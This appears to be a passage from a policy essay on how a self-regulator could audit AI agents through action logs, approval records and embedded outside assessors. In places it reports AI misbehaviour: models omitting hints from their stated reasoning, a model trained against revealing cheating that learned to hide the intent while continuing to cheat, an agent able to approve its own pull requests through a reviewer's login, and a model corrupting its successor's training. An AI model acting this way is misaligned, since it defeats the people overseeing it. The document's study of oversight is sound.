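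If Ruiz instead approves "refunds under $50 this week", the approval needs a limit on each payment, a limit on the total and an end date. Without a limit on the total, the agent could make a thousand $49 payments that Ruiz never intended.

When software approves an action, the approver field should contain the rule, its version and the person who set it, not the name of whoever was logged in. Kainan and Hershman's format omits the reviewer when nobody reviewed the work, so a policy that requires a reviewer would block that work. But a blank field can also mean that the software lost the name, so an explicit "none" would be clearer. If a request expires or someone closes the window, the log should show that nobody answered.

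A log should record refusals in as much detail as approvals, since they show that a person was able to stop the agent. Refusals are also easy to lose. The payment service has no record of a refused payment, and SWE-agent's logs omitted most of the tool calls that its harness rejected, so the authorization server should keep its own record of refusals.

For an interruption, the log should show who ordered the stop, when they ordered it, when the agent stopped, and what it did in between. If Ruiz pressed "stop" at 10:00:00 and the agent made three more payments before it halted at 10:00:20, the firm has a problem with its stop button that an entry reading only "stopped by ruiz" would hide.

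Kühlewind and Birkholz also want a record of each action that should have gone to a person but did not. The harness can hardly write this record at the time, because it would have referred the action to a person if it had detected the need. Someone has to find these cases later by comparing actions with the policy in force, which is another reason to record the policy's version.

### How long to keep the record

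Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require developers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is too short for a self-regulator that visits once a year, because a firm could lawfully have deleted the logs from the first half of the year before the visit. US brokers must keep order tickets for three years.

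A reasonable compromise would be to keep the short fields for three years and the bulky text, such as emails and account pages, for one, or longer if a complaint or investigation concerned it. Kainan and Hershman note that a signed summary still holds its information after a firm deletes the underlying logs for privacy reasons. The summary would show that Ruiz opened an account history with hash 90be, but without a copy of the page, an examiner could no longer check whether it contained the right date.

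Grants need a different retention rule. If a manager approves a standing permission in 2026 and an agent last uses it in 2029, the firm should keep the approval for three years after that use.

### Removing private details

Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend that records refer to conversations and tool results by their hashes and keep the content under separate controls. The refund record treats the email this way but keeps the amount and the customer's code readable. When a firm removes something from a record, it should note what kind of information it removed, who removed it and why. Otherwise an examiner can't tell a redaction from a gap.

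The hash of a request has to cover everything that determines what the request does. Munoz's basic hash covers the body of a request but not the address it goes to, so identical instructions to two different services could produce the same hash. Munoz addresses this with an optional signature over the whole request.

Some information, such as access tokens, should never enter the log. An access token works like a temporary password, so anyone who stole the log could use a token that was still valid. The IETF draft recommends logging only a token's identifier or hash.

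The identifier that links the records of one task could also let outside services track a customer from one company to another. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier, or encrypting the shared one so that only an auditor can read it. Either method protects the customer but makes it harder for anyone except the auditor to notice that two records conflict.

### Whether to keep the model's stated reasoning

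Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Kainan and Hershman's session logs include it. R2 might have written, "The customer cancelled in May, so we owe six months." An examiner would find this reasoning useful, but it may not be the real reason for the proposal. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accounts that rationalize an outcome from explanations that someone can test.

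In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into test questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are old now and newer ones may do better, but the result is a reason not to treat an agent's failure to mention a factor as proof that the factor had no influence.

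The reasoning a model does write down can still reveal cheating. Also in 2025, OpenAI researchers had one model monitor another for cheating on coding tasks. The monitoring model caught 95% of cases when it could read the other model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. When the researchers then trained a model with penalties for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating.

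If a self-regulator punished firms for what their agents wrote in their reasoning, developers would have a motive to train agents not to write it. The self-regulator would do better to let firms keep the reasoning for a limited time, perhaps as long as the other text, and to treat it only as a lead. An investigator could test R2's explanation by giving the agent the same email with a different cancellation date. If the proposed refund changed to match, the explanation would be much more credible. Some providers give their customers only a summary of the reasoning, so some firms could not follow a rule that required them to keep the full text.

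### Cost and over-collection

Storage would cost little. The refund record takes up about one kilobyte, so ten million such records would fit in about ten gigabytes. Screen images would add about two terabytes if each took up 200 kilobytes, so the record contains a layout number and the displayed values instead of an image. The firm has to keep a copy of each layout so that it can redraw the screen for an examiner.

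People's time is more expensive. Typing a five-second reason for each of 400 requests would take Ruiz 33 minutes a day, and most of the reasons would soon become "OK". A firm should ask for reasons only when a reviewer edits or refuses a request, because those reasons are the most likely to be specific. Connecting the harness, the authorization server and the payment service so that they share identifiers would probably be the largest expense, and would burden small firms the most.

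Every extra field also reveals more about customers and staff. The refund record contains details of a customer's dispute and of what Ruiz was doing, timed to the second. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields needed to reach a verdict, with limits on access and storage time. The same principle can keep the main record short. For example, the IETF draft requires a record of any risk assessment that influenced a decision, but the implementation Munoz describes does not calculate a risk score. A firm whose policy depends on such a score should record it, but other firms have no reason to create one for the log.

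## What a self-regulator could see through agent logs

Even if every firm kept the full record of each payment and email its agents handled, a self-regulator might do little with it, just as the NASD did little with its trade data in the 1990s. US stock regulators can use trade records to discipline violators because six conditions hold. Firms have to join the self-regulator, they report the same kinds of events, and another party usually records each event too. Violations tend to form patterns, regulators have the staff and software to find them, and the penalties are heavy enough to matter to firms. Few of these conditions hold so far for companies that use AI agents.

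### The six conditions

A broker cannot escape an investigation by resigning from FINRA, because membership is compulsory. No law requires a company that uses AI agents to join anything comparable. The body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning appears to be for developers, but it is mostly their customers who decide whether a person approves an agent's actions. A firm running a freely downloadable model in its own harness might have no connection with that body. OpenAI's public reports on its agents' misbehaviour, made under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, are also voluntary.

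Brokers and banks already have regulators. FINRA could require its members to keep agent logs by filing a rule change with the SEC. The federal banking agencies, by contrast, issued guidance in April 2026 (SR 26-2) on how banks should test and control the models they rely on, but it doesn't cover agents. As Hsu and colleagues explain, the guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI and refers banks to their broader risk-management practices. Hsu, who once headed one of those agencies, sees this as a regulatory vacuum. Supervisors can still examine a bank's agents, but they have no common list of what to ask for.

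Membership also matters when agents from different companies deal with each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that a single organisation governs, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. One organisation can control every agent only in the first case. If a member's purchasing agent negotiates with a non-member's sales agent, the self-regulator can demand records only from the member.

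*A standard event* is easy to define for stocks, because firms can do only a limited number of things with an order. An agent can delete a customer's file by calling a deletion tool, typing a command or running a script it wrote earlier, and each method leaves a different log entry. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, from reading data to creating other agents, based mostly on how hard the actions are to undo. A self-regulator could use such classes to decide which actions firms must report. But several agents can split up a job, with one retrieving data, another preparing a payment and a third submitting it. The self-regulator would then have to combine their records to see the whole action.

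In stock trading, someone other than the firm also records most events. With AI agents, banks and mail systems record many of the effects of their actions, but usually only the firm records the approval.

A self-regulator can detect a broker who profits by delaying orders because the broker has to do it many times to earn much, which leaves a pattern. A reviewer who approves everything within four seconds and an agent that pays one customer fifty refunds of $99 also leave patterns. But an agent can leak a customer list in a single action. A self-regulator could use the log to work out what had happened, but it would have had no earlier leaks from which to anticipate this one.

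Many firms also run agents on the same model or harness, so a new fault may appear at all of them within days, a pattern that is less common among traders. A firm might dismiss two odd payments as chance, but a self-regulator with data from 200 such firms would see 400. This is probably the best argument for collecting some agent data centrally.

*Staff and tools* are plentiful in finance, where the CAT has to support thousands of regulatory users, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has six people working inside Anthropic. There are many agents to examine, with 20,000 employees building them at the bank BNY alone, according to Hsu and colleagues. Language models can read logs much faster than people, but the models that Dai and colleagues tested overstated the evidence for their answers.

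The hardest condition for a voluntary body to meet would be having a sanction that hurts. FINRA can end a broker's career, but a company expelled from an AI standards body would still be able to operate. Expulsion would be a serious threat only if insurers, large customers or governments refused to deal with non-members, or if members had some legal protection.

### Three deployments

How much a log can establish about supervision depends heavily on what the agent does:

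| Condition | Coding agent at a software firm | Payment and email agent at a bank | Research agent at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory oversight | No | Yes, by government supervisors | No |
| Standard event | Mostly | For payments, less so for emails | No |
| Second writer | The code host, if another company runs it | Payment network, outside mail service | Perhaps a cloud provider, for computing time |
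| Violations form patterns | Some | Many | Few |
| Staff and tools | Testing software, but no examiners | Bank examiners without a standard method for agents | A few outside assessors |
| Sanction that hurts | Loss of customers | Fines and limits on business | Mostly bad publicity |

A coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone reviews before merging them into the shared code. In an example by Hsu and colleagues, the agent may read code, run tests and open pull requests, but a person has to approve any merge. The code host records which account approved which version, and it can block unapproved merges. A self-regulator could use those records, and a history of when the block was on, to establish that another account had approved every change before it was merged. Comments on particular lines would be good evidence that someone had read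 those lines.

The code host's log shows which account approved a change, but not who was using the account. If the agent opens pull requests under its own account and can also use a developer's login, it can approve its own work, and the log will show an ordinary approval. An examiner would have to test whether the agent could access any reviewer's login.

The records would measure the quantity of review better than its quality. Each week, the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests written by agents and reviewed by humans. At 30 minutes each, the reviews would take 650 hours, a week's work for about 16 people. At three minutes each, they would take 65 hours, less than a week's work for two people. A self-regulator could compare such totals with a firm's staffing and reject some claims of careful review, but it could not tell whether someone who spent 30 minutes on a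 change had understood it.

**The bank's agent** is the deployment most like stock trading. By matching payments to grants, an examiner could confirm that an authorised person had approved each amount and recipient before the money left. The examiner could also see from the log when careful supervision was impossible, as on the day Ruiz had 32 seconds for each request.

Some payments have no independent record, such as a transfer between two customers of the same bank that never passes through an outside network. The customers might notice a wrong amount, but they wouldn't know whether anyone had approved the transfer. Emails are even harder to check. A mail gateway can confirm that the approved message went out, but someone has to read it to discover that the agent promised a refund the bank doesn't owe.

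If the log suggested that people were approving payments by reflex, a regulator could reclassify the agent instead of fining the bank. Hsu and colleagues define five tiers of autonomy, from T0 to T4. At T2 a person approves every material action, while at T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. If a bank claims T2 but its logs show reflexive approval, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3, regardless of its settings. The bank would then have to show that its other controls were good enough for an agent that works mostly alone. The regulator could act on a pattern of approvals without proving that any particular one was careless.

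An agent doing research inside an AI company may edit training code, run experiments and test other models. Most of this work stays inside the company's systems, and the company usually controls the model, the harness, the log and the software that monitors the agent. If the company rents its computers, the cloud provider can confirm how many ran and for how long, but probably not what the agent was trying to do.

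An examiner could use a log to see which experiments ran and who approved them, but would have to trust the company to have logged everything. The log could not show whether the approver would have noticed a small, harmful change in an experiment that one agent had designed and another had checked. Experiments are also harder to check than payments, which have a correct amount and recipient, because even experts may disagree about whether an experiment was a good idea.

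Poor supervision of the models a company uses internally could also do the most damage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise during such use, often long before release. For example, a model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo, which tests AI models for such behaviour, points out that outsiders who see only the finished model would miss this.

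The companies' own monitoring is not yet a reliable substitute. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In an October 2026 review, METR found gaps in what OpenAI's internal monitoring covered.

### What outsiders can see in 2026

Outside assessors have gained considerable access in a year. In 2025, OpenAI's contracts required assessors to get its written approval before publishing, according to excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

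In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's team had started work. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can make them remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

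Redactions can still remove most of the best evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and to publish its main conclusions. The same day, it also published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

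When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to provide the missing evidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, said in a letter of December 4 that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". No public body has yet checked METR's evidence as the SEC checked the NASD's.

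OpenAI's program is narrower. On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each investigates agreed questions and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before publication. That request was one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

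The assignments are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo may also publicly explain the limits of its access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

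In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

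These restrictions matter for logs because an employee may know about an agent that nobody connected to the logging system. An assessor who could read every log but couldn't talk to anyone might never learn that the agent existed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's voluntary program but says it falls short of Altman's promise. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, criticizes the older arrangement more harshly, arguing that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself discloses the ties. The point about authority is the most serious, because an examiner is poorly placed to punish a company that can dismiss it. But METR has told the public things that Anthropic alone might not have, so the arrangement is much better for learning about a company than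 for disciplining it.

### Who could run it

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own assessors, but a self-regulator would have to choose the assessors itself and have some leverage over companies that disliked the results. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposed legal protection as that leverage. Governments would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would similarly have let the state approve private certifiers, and an early version gave certified developers a defence in injury cases. The bill did not pass that year.

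Legal protection would supply the missing sanction, since a developer that lost its certificate would also lose the protection. But people harmed by a certified system might be unable to sue even if the certifier had done a poor job. Competition among certifiers could make this worse, because developers could choose the most lenient one, as sellers of mortgage bonds did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A single industry body would prevent this, but it could end up serving its members' interests, as the NASD did. In either case, a government agency would need to oversee whoever issued the certificates and have the power to see the logs they had relied on.

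Existing regulators are the obvious choice for overseeing agents at banks and brokerages, because they already have compulsory oversight and can impose real penalties. A new body would make more sense for AI companies' internal research, where no regulator has comparable powers. It would need a legal right of access, because otherwise a company could end an awkward investigation.

Whoever runs the body could not test every agent equally thoroughly. The Agent Reliability Profile, the statement of an agent's permissions and controls that Hsu and colleagues propose, has three levels:

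| Level | Who checks | What it could establish about a payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asserted | The firm compiles its documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent | The firm says that a person approves every payment |
| 2. Validated | The firm tests the agent in its own systems | The approval step worked in the firm's tests |
| 3. Verified | A qualified outside assessor runs the tests | The approval step worked in tests that someone else ran |

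A profile gets separate levels for the agent's autonomy, setting, permitted actions and controls, and the lowest becomes the overall level. An agent at level 1 for autonomy and level 3 for everything else would be level 1 overall. This prevents a firm from using well-tested software controls to distract from unproven human supervision. Even an outside assessor needs the deployment's real approval logs to judge autonomy, because a software test can't show how people behave day to day.

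The profile is a working draft, and nobody has yet decided who would qualify as an independent assessor, how to handle conflicts of interest, or whether a registry would check a sample of the profiles. Critics have raised the same questions about METR and OpenAI's assessors.

### Continuous reports, samples and visits

A self-regulator could collect a few fields about every important action, much as the CAT does for orders. It could also examine a sample of full records or send examiners to the firm. Each method would catch things the others miss.

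Suppose a bank's agents make a million payments a year, fifty of them without approval. If the bank continuously reported its payments and approvals, a computer could match them and find all fifty, provided that both records were complete. A random sample of 300 payments would have only a 1.5% chance of including any of them.

Matching would find none of the unread approvals, because each has a valid grant. A random sample of 20 approved payments would have about a 99% chance of including at least one. The examiners would still have to recognise it, and they could misjudge a single case, but a few dozen cases would give them a fair idea of how the bank supervised its agents.

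Neither method would find an agent missing from the records. According to Hsu and colleagues, many financial institutions struggle to say which agents they are running and what those agents may do. Examiners visiting a firm could compare its list of agents with its user accounts and its bills for AI models, and ask employees what they actually use. They could also test whether the stop button works.

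Inspection findings go out of date quickly, because a firm may change its model several times between annual visits. The example profiles in the draft last only a month, or until the next important change. If firms continuously reported the version of each agent, the self-regulator would know when to come back. Surprise visits would give a firm less time to prepare, and resident examiners would give it almost none. But resident examiners are expensive and may grow friendly with the people they examine, so they suit a handful of large AI companies better than thousands of small firms.

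For the bank's agent, a self-regulator could reasonably start with continuous reports and use samples and visits to judge the quality of review. For the coding agent, it could get the list of merges from the code host and sample from it. For the research agent, it would have to send examiners first, because the company itself would write nearly all of the reports, and collecting more of them would add little until examiners had checked on site how the company produced them.
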